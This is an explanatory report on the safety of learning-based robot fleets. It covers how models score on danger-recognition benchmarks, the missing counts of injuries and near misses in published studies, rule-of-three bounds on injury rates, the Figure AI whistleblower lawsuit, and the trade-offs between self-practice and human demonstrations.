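In September 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the test and tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on text, video and pictures.

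| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the most likely injury from a written scenario | 92.3% on average for the three top models |
| Judging how an action would change the risk | 74% for the best model |
| Obeying a robot's physical limits in a picture | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models had a lot of general knowledge about danger but did worse at judging the effect of an action, which a filter like AutoRT's has to do. They also did worse with video than with text. GPT-5's accuracy at recognizing risks was 40 points lower with video, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

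The last row of the table covers rules like AutoRT's E1 and E2. In a typical case, the prompt states that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing above 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. One point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. The top models often failed on limits involving the gripper, such as whether an object would twist out of its grasp. A model may therefore misapply a robot's limits to what the camera shows, even when the prompt states them, as AutoRT's did.

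Jindal and colleagues reduced a robotics model's rule violations through training. They first gave it 200 examples in which it had to list every object in the picture, check each one against the rule, and only then answer. They then used reinforcement learning to penalize any remaining violations. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all those tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. The result may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the same procedure generated both the training examples and the test.

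GPT-5 mini still scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming risks, which is a problem because robots often need small models to react quickly or work without an internet connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining such a model with a separate reasoning model and with low-level software that prevents collisions and limits force.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's second main report, includes the new tests and describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts. The team was also developing automated attacks to look for weaknesses in the models.

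### Danger that begins after the task does

AutoRT's filter screened tasks before the robot moved. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many household risks arise later, during tasks that sound harmless. Wiping a desk is safe until somebody puts a hot drink in the sponge's path. Refusing the task beforehand would be excessive, and stopping halfway may leave the hazard in place, so the robot has to notice the drink and work around it.

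Success rates don't measure how often this goes wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated robots against safety conditions throughout each episode. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety condition. AutoRT's measures would have counted those runs as successful episodes of suitable tasks.

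Google DeepMind's newest test addresses part of this gap. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model while it directs a second model that moves the robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that it measures:

1. refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
2. triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
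3. keeping the second model from attempting tasks it is unlikely to manage;
4. asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

AutoRT's filter was meant to do the first and third of these. Its teleoperation option resembled the fourth, but the software usually chose it at random, whether or not the model was uncertain. The second is new, since in AutoRT only the force limit or a watching person could stop a robot in the middle of a movement.

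*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the latest reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. The model also outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. But in a separate test of locating the moment an event occurs in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than a metre in that time, so a robot near people also needs a faster sensor that can stop it directly.

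*ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because testing the model does not certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. The paper is promoting its own certification scheme, but the point is sound because the same model could control a light arm behind a barrier or a heavy humanoid in a corridor. Google DeepMind does not present the model as a substitute for such checks. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure or kill someone.

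## What injuries, damage and near misses were reported

The published accounts of Google's fleets describe in detail how the teams tried to prevent accidents, but contain very little about accidents themselves. The clearest harm to people was back pain, which ended two experiments with manual resets, and the clearest damage was to gripper fingers, which wore down or broke. The safety passages do not cover whether a robot ever hit a person.

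### Protections without counts

Herzog and colleagues introduce the waste-sorting robots' three protections as a way to prevent damage "to the robot and its environment", without mentioning injuries to people. Their table of the office deployments lists days, station visits and the reduction in contamination. It does not list collisions, force stops or emergency stops, although office workers used the same stations every day.

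AutoRT's robots also worked near people. Ahn and colleagues designed the system for buildings where people and robots both move around freely. The software guided the robots to promising places using a list of about 70 familiar names, including "human". That entry probably had little effect, because the software averaged all the names, but it shows that the team did not design the search to avoid people.

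The staff were probably the most exposed. Ahn and colleagues thank 16 people for collecting data, testing models and supervising robots, and seven more for setting up and maintaining the robots. Their list of safeguards does not include how many hours these people spent within a robot's reach, or how often anyone pressed the emergency-stop button. The closest figure to a count of near misses is the 14 unsuitable tasks that operators refused to do, though some of those may not have been dangerous.

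Ibarz and colleagues warn of "costly repairs" but don't say how many their own robots needed. They also say that the walking robots misbehaved "occasionally" but give no count, so it could have been one run in ten or one in a thousand.

Publishing the number of force stops would have helped, but readers would also need to know what caused them, because the gripper could have hit a hand or only touched the edge of a tray. A useful log would record what the robot touched, how fast it was moving and whether anyone was within reach.

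### Why silence is weak evidence

Robot-learning studies aim to show how well a method works, so their authors have little reason to mention a bumped shoulder or a broken mug. In these studies, most authors also worked for the company that owned the robots. Some problems came out only later. Ibarz and colleagues reported the 5% drop in performance from worn fingers in 2020, four years after the study of the arms involved.

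The teams may also have missed some events, such as a collision at night or a blow from a robot's elbow. An office worker who gets a light knock from a robot may not report it.

The more likely a study would be to mention an incident, the stronger the evidence that none happened when it mentions none. To use invented numbers, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that a robot bumped into someone during a project, and a 20% chance that the study would mention a bump if one had happened. If the study mentions none, the probability of a bump falls only from 50% to 44%. If the chance of a mention were 90%, it would fall to 9%.

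Serious injuries are more likely than bumps to be publicly reported, but the reports may be in court files, regulators' records or former employees' accounts. Research papers are therefore a poor substitute for these sources.

### What 9,527 hours without an injury would mean

Even a complete record with no injuries would leave a lot of uncertainty about the risk. By the *rule of three*, if an event does not happen in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

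The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If every trial has probability *p* of an injury, the chance of no injury in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the left side is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. With 100 trials the bound is 3%, and 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

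The same reasoning works for hours. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody was injured in the 9,527 robot-hours of the waste-sorting project. The upper bound would then be 3/9,527 injuries per robot-hour, or about 63 per 200,000 robot-hours.

American injury statistics use 200,000 hours as a base because 100 full-time employees work roughly that many hours in a year, as EHS Today's *MSHA Announces Low Mining Injury Rate in 2025* (2026) explains. US mines had 1.74 reportable injuries per 200,000 hours in 2025. Private industry as a whole had 2.3 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *IIF News Releases*.

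The illustrative upper bound of 63 is about 27 times the private-industry rate of 2.3. It is that high because 9,527 hours are too few to rule out such a rate, and it is not evidence that the robots were 27 times as dangerous as an average job. At the private-industry rate, there would be about a 90% chance of no injuries over that many hours. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be about a third. The fleet would have needed about 261,000 hours without an injury to bring the upper bound down to 2.3.

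The data would be almost useless for comparing death rates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 3.5 fatal injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in 2023, so the fleet would have had to run for about 170 million hours without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

The same record can look much safer when injuries are counted per attempt instead of per hour. The robots made about 572,500 attempts in the classrooms and offices, so the rule of three also gives an upper bound of one injury in about 190,000 attempts. At about 60 attempts an hour, that is the same rate as 63 injuries per 200,000 hours.

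The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and equally risky. These were not, because the policies changed over the two years and robots running the same software can all make the same mistake. A clean record would therefore be evidence about the average risk during the project, but not about the risk of the next version of the software.

### Robot-hours are not working hours

A workplace injury rate divides injuries by the hours people worked. The waste-sorting figure counts the hours robots ran, which can be far more or far fewer.

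If two staff members spend an hour in a classroom with 20 active robots, that hour adds 20 robot-hours but only two hours of human exposure. If the whole project had been like this, the 9,527 robot-hours would have included about 950 hours of exposure, and the upper bound of 63 injuries per 200,000 robot-hours would become about 630 per 200,000 hours of exposure. In a busy cafeteria, ten people might spend an hour near one robot, adding ten hours of exposure for one robot-hour. Without a record of who was nearby, nobody can convert injuries per robot-hour into injuries per hour of exposure.

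Only about 6% of the attempts took place in the offices. If these took as long as the others, they account for about 540 of the hours, and the upper bound for the offices alone would be roughly 1,100 injuries per 200,000 robot-hours. The evidence is therefore weakest for people who had no part in the project and no training in how to behave around the robots.

The two rates also cover different harms. The private-industry rate includes all recordable cases, such as strained backs, falls and infections. In nursing and residential care alone, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 21,200 respiratory illnesses in 2024 and 5,100 in 2025. A robot's injury rate would exclude nearly all such cases, so a robot could match the private-industry rate and still be very dangerous.

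### What companies have to report

In 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads, so outsiders can learn of those crashes without relying on the companies' research papers. The order does not cover robots that drive along office corridors.

US workplace rules cover some injuries that a robot might cause, but they deal with harm to workers rather than how a machine behaves. Employers generally have to record work-related injuries that need more than first aid, although many small or low-risk businesses are exempt from routine record-keeping. Employers must also report deaths and hospital admissions to the authorities.

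The difference is easiest to see with four invented events in an office.

| Event | Driverless-car crash report | Employer's injury record |
|---|---|---|
| An arm stops just short of someone's face | No | No |
| An arm knocks a laptop off a desk and breaks it | No | No |
| A gripper bruises a hand, which needs only ice | No | No |
| A gripper breaks an employee's finger | No | Yes, unless the employer is exempt |

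The first three events would be valuable warnings, because the same movement could injure someone next time. But neither set of rules requires a robotics laboratory to report them, or to publish its robot-hours, emergency stops or hours of human exposure. Google could have followed both without publishing any of the figures missing from its studies.

Even the broken finger would be hard for an outsider to find in the national statistics, because the Bureau publishes estimates by industry and type of case. One injury in a robot laboratory would not be identifiable in its industry's total.

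### The lawsuit against Figure AI

On November 21, 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. According to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025), Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him days later, in September. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

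Gruendel also claims that Figure AI showed investors a product-safety plan and then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges in the complaint that the company dismissed safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. According to Mike Kalil's blog post about the lawsuit, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel's warnings covered employees as well as future customers, and the claim about force refers to tests of the Figure 02 model.

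A Figure AI spokesperson told reporters that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute the allegations in court. According to the complaint, the company originally gave a "change in business direction" as the reason. If so, the company changed its explanation, but that would not establish that the robots were unsafe.

Many useful machines are strong enough to kill someone, and the danger depends on whether speed limits, sensors and barriers keep them from doing so. The alleged gash would be stronger evidence of danger than the robots' strength, because it would mean that a robot had used damaging force when nobody intended it to. But the news reports do not include what went wrong, how close anyone was, or how many hours the robots had run without a similar malfunction.

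The OECD's public database of AI incidents also lists the lawsuit, under the title *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). The entry's AI-generated summary only repeats the lawsuit's claims, so it should not count as a second source. Such a database can list only what someone has already made public.

A damaged refrigerator door would not appear in an employer's injury record or a driverless-car crash report. If the allegation is true, outsiders learned of the malfunction only because the company and its head of product safety fell out. A company with a large fleet could publish much better evidence fairly quickly. Figure AI, for example, had about 740 robots in operation by the end of June 2026. Running continuously, they would match the waste-sorting project's 9,527 robot-hours in about 13 hours and reach 261,000 in about 15 days.

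## How the fleets compare with one another and with fleets today

The table covers the five fleets that gathered data mostly without a person steering.

| | 2016 arms | QT-Opt | MT-Opt | Waste sorting | AutoRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 6 to 14 at a time | 7 | 7 | 20 in classrooms, 23 in offices | 53 in total, a little over 20 at once |
| Duration | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months | 24 months | 7 months |
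| Episodes | About 800,000 | About 580,000, then 28,000 more | About 800,000 | About 572,500 | About 77,000 |
| Setting | Bins in a laboratory | Bins in a laboratory | Hinged pairs of bins in laboratories | Waste stations in classrooms and three office buildings | Four office buildings, including rooms set up for practice |
| Who or what judged success | Finger position and drop test | Drop test | Trained success detector | People looking at images | Not reported |
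| Who watched | Not reported | One operator for seven arms in working hours, nobody at night | Not reported | Operators on site, ratio not reported | One person for 3 to 5 mobile robots or up to 8 stationary ones |
| What limited motion | Limits on the gripper's position | Limits on the gripper's position, force stop | Not reported | Limits on gripper and base, obstacle map, force stop | Driving boundary, force stop, emergency-stop button |

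AutoRT had the most robots but produced the fewest episodes, about a tenth as many as MT-Opt's seven arms. It ran for less than half as long as MT-Opt. Each AutoRT robot also had to drive to a scene and get a task from a language model before starting, while an arm above a bin could begin its next attempt within seconds.

### Who moves the robot

In the first four projects, hand-written programs and learned policies moved the robots. For RT-1, people steered the robot in all 130,000 recordings. AutoRT combined both approaches, with people steering only 4% of its episodes, but Ahn and colleagues gave those episodes priority because their movements varied most.

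Some of the leading fleets of 2026 start with people and add self-practice later. For *Learning from Fleet Experience*, researchers from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI used a site that supports 100 two-armed robots, nearly twice AutoRT's total. They trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone into its box, in three stages:

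1. People demonstrate the task, and the policy learns to copy them.
2. The robots attempt the task while operators watch and take over when something goes wrong. The policy trains on these corrections.
3. The robots practise without corrections, and the policy trains on its own successful attempts.

| After training on | Average success, five tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Corrections | 81.0% |
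| The robots' own attempts | 97.3% |

Each policy made 120 attempts per task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The corrections added more percentage points to the success rate than self-practice did. But self-practice cut the remaining failure rate from 19% to under 3%, which matters a great deal when a person has to deal with each failure.

Six human operators attempted the same tasks by teleoperation and succeeded about 81% of the time. These policies did better, although Brohan and colleagues had warned that a model that copies people may never outperform them. The policies probably managed this because in the last stage they copied only attempts that had worked. The scoring may also have helped the policies, because on three of the tasks more than eight seconds without progress counted as a failure, and human operators tend to hesitate.

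Physical Intelligence, whose robot completed most of Holson's household challenges, had already returned to training on robots' own attempts in late 2025 with RECAP, a method that combines those attempts with demonstrations and corrections. A second network estimates whether each recorded movement was better or worse than expected. The policy receives that estimate during training, so it can learn from a bad movement without imitating it.

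Wang and colleagues credit RECAP with substantial gains on individual tasks, but object that it adapts slowly because the robots must finish a round of collecting data before training begins. Their own fleet of 16 AgiBot robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps. A single policy learned eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. After four hours of practice, with people stepping in when needed, it averaged a score of 0.95 out of 1.

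### Who judges success

Judging success became less automatic as the tasks became more complicated. The first arms could check their own grasps, but MT-Opt needed a trained success detector, and the waste-sorting team went back to human labels.

MT-Opt's detector needed only the final images of an episode because Kalashnikov and colleagues had chosen tasks whose outcome was visible in them. Many newer tasks can't be judged from the final images alone. In the flower-arranging test in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robot fails if it grasps two stems at once, inserts them in the wrong order or stops making progress for too long, and a picture of the finished vase would show none of these mistakes.

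People still do much of this work in the newest fleets. Operators marked every practice attempt by the 96 robots as a success or a failure. When Wang and colleagues tested longer tasks, trained evaluators scored each step and gave half a point for a step that needed a second try.

Vision-language models could take over some of the labelling, since they can judge a task without labelled examples of it. But FailBench tested 13 detectors, and the best had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. The harm such a detector does depends on how often the robot succeeds.

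A mediocre success detector is much more useful once the robot usually succeeds, which is another reason to begin with human demonstrations. Suppose a detector misjudges 23% of successes and 23% of failures. AutoRT's robots succeeded in about 23% of their attempts, so in 100 attempts the detector would correctly recognize about 18 successes but also label about 18 failures as successes, and half of the supposed successes would be false. If the robot succeeded 79% of the time, as the phone-packing policy did before its self-practice, only about 7% of the supposed successes would be false.

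### What contains the robot

The arms in the first three fleets stood in one place and worked over bins. Engineers knew where the gripper needed to go, and people had little reason to put their hands there while an arm was moving. The waste-sorting robots were also limited to a permitted area, but office staff used the same space. AutoRT's driving boundaries could enclose a whole kitchen, so its team added written rules about what the robots should attempt and required a person to keep them in view.

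Larger areas gave the robots more to practise on, but they also made safety depend more on judgement. A limit on the gripper's position works even if the software cannot identify what is in the bin, whereas a rule against sharp objects works only if a model or a person recognises a knife as sharp.

The AgiBot robots have a mobile base, but the policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* control only the two arms and their grippers, so a policy can't drive the robot into anyone. Operators monitored safety during the practice the study describes, and all five tasks took place on a table. This setup is closer to the arms of 2016 than to AutoRT, though the tasks are much harder. Google DeepMind has continued to develop written safety rules for robots, mainly through its ASIMOV tests of whether models recognize danger.

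Newer policies also make one old safeguard harder to use. The search in *QT-Opt* could discard a forbidden movement and pick another. The AgiBot policies produce about a second of movement at once, as a series of 30 target positions for the joints. If one of these positions is unsafe, the control software has no ranked alternatives, so it has to correct the movement, stop the robot or run the policy again.

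The policies also run in a data centre, so commands can arrive late. About 98% of transfers of movement commands took no more than a quarter of a second, and fewer than 1% took over a second. A late command causes the most trouble if the robot's control program has crashed and restarted in the meantime, because the command may no longer fit the robot's position. The software therefore records which program each command was meant for, and a restarted program discards commands meant for the one that crashed.

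### How many robots one person can watch

AutoRT had far more capable models than QT-Opt, yet each person watched fewer robots when AutoRT ran on mobile ones. One person could watch more when the same system ran on stationary robots, so the models were not the main limit on how many robots a person could watch.

If each robot needs attention for a fraction *f* of the time, one person can serve at most 1/*f* robots, a limit like the one on teleoperation in AutoRT.

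Better models lower *f* only if the robot's mistakes take up most of the person's time. A grasping arm resets its own task by dropping the object back into the bin, but when a robot packs a phone into a box, somebody has to unpack it before the next attempt. They have to do this after successes as well as failures, so a policy that succeeds more often does not reduce the work. A faster policy increases it, because the robot finishes more attempts per hour.

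*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes one day of practice with 96 robots. The fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, each of which needed a label and a reset. If labeling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, which is a guess, the work would keep 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. At a minute per attempt, it would take one person for every four robots.

The whole fleet stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch, whereas QT-Opt's arms had kept working at night. Outside the break, an average of 65 robots were doing the task at once. Faults took only 1.3% of the robots' time, so most of the other pauses were probably for resets and labels.

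The 96 robots recorded 9,834 attempts that day. MT-Opt's seven arms, running continuously for 24 hours, could produce more than twice as many because their attempts were short and the bins reset automatically. Packing a phone is a much more useful skill than lifting a toy carrot, but it takes far longer to practise.

Correcting robots takes more attention than labelling their attempts. When the AgiBot fleet trained on human corrections, adding robots helped at first, but the gains levelled off on two tasks and success fell on a third. The researchers suggest that the operators could not watch and correct so many robots well, but note that the data also changed as the fleet grew, which may also explain the results.

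### Whether self-gathered data repays its cost

The main argument for self-practice is that it saves labour. Somebody has to reset the phone box whether a person or a policy packed it, but a demonstration also occupies an operator throughout. Teleoperating 96 robots at once would take 96 operators. AutoRT's scripted policy also saved labour, and it supplied most of the project's successful episodes.

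Critics object that episodes that robots collect on their own often fail and contain little variety, as AutoRT's scripted episodes did. Failure is less of a problem for fleets that begin self-practice with a policy that already works most of the time. Low variety is still a problem for them, because a policy that copies its own successes trains mostly on movements it can already make.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an experiment in which sixteen robots practised packing phones. Training the policy on its successful attempts, all weighted equally, lowered its success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%. Mirchandani and colleagues found that adding a robot's own successes to its training data helped much less than adding a few more human demonstrations.

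With the same number of robots, the policy reached 86.7% when the software used failures to choose which parts of the successful attempts to practice more. The difference between 64.2% and 86.7% is too large to attribute to chance with 120 trials each, which is good evidence that failures are useful. The improvement over the starting rate of 79.2% is less certain. Only the larger fleet, with 96 robots, clearly improved on that rate, reaching 98.3%.

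Even with this method, the policies for packing phones and assembling a stool were worse after eight robots practised than before. The researchers suspect that so few robots did not produce enough different successes to match the failures. However, every robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also collected more data. Eight robots might have caught up if they had practised for longer.

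Wang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of the methods' results for the same robot time, giving each method four hours on the robots. The scores below are for four long tasks: making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

| Training | Score on long tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 |
| The same, then four hours of practice, imitating successes | 0.73 |
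| Reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.79 |
| The same, then four hours of practice, using successes and failures | 0.91 |

Practice added 0.05 to the imitation method and 0.12 to the reinforcement-learning method. The difference also suggests that failures are worth keeping, although the two methods started with different policies and differed in other ways. People could step in during practice with both methods, so the gains did not come from the robots' own attempts alone. The stored data also included human demonstrations and sessions in which people guided the robots through likely failures.

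RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method, scored 0.77 on these tasks. This is weak evidence against it, because the researchers who tested it were promoting a rival method and had adapted RECAP to learn several tasks at once. The 96-robot study also reported worse results for RECAP than for its own method, but gave RECAP only one round of improvement.

Supporters of self-practice also argue that working robots meet conditions nobody would think to stage. The best evidence for this comes from the office waste stations, although they supplied only a small share of that project's attempts. The newer results provide little evidence about such conditions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes its data as experience from deployment, but all its robots practised at one collection site, on prepared tasks that staff reset.

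Self-practice also has problems that a success rate does not show. During the day with 96 robots, 30 faults affected 22 of them. Nineteen of the faults began with a computer or the network, and nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. The software restarted the affected robots' programs while the others continued. Stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after each fault would have lost about 14% of the day's attempts, according to a calculation from the logs. Making every robot wait for the slowest one before each policy update would have lost two-thirds of the attempts.

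People still have to repair broken joints, even though software can restart a program. The researchers thank more than 50 people for help that included site coordination, robot maintenance and calibration. The fleet also used 48 graphics processors in a data centre. The waste-sorting project had similar overheads, as Herzog and colleagues ran 5,000 simulation jobs alongside the real robots and spent considerable time maintaining a steady flow of data through the training system.

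The evidence so far favours demonstrations for teaching a robot a new task, and self-practice for making it reliable at a task it can already do. It does not show which is the better use of money, because the experiments compare success rates, numbers of robots and robot hours, but not total costs. A direct test would give two teams the same budget for staff, repairs and computing, with one spending it on more demonstrations and the other on self-practice, and then compare their policies on the same unfamiliar objects.
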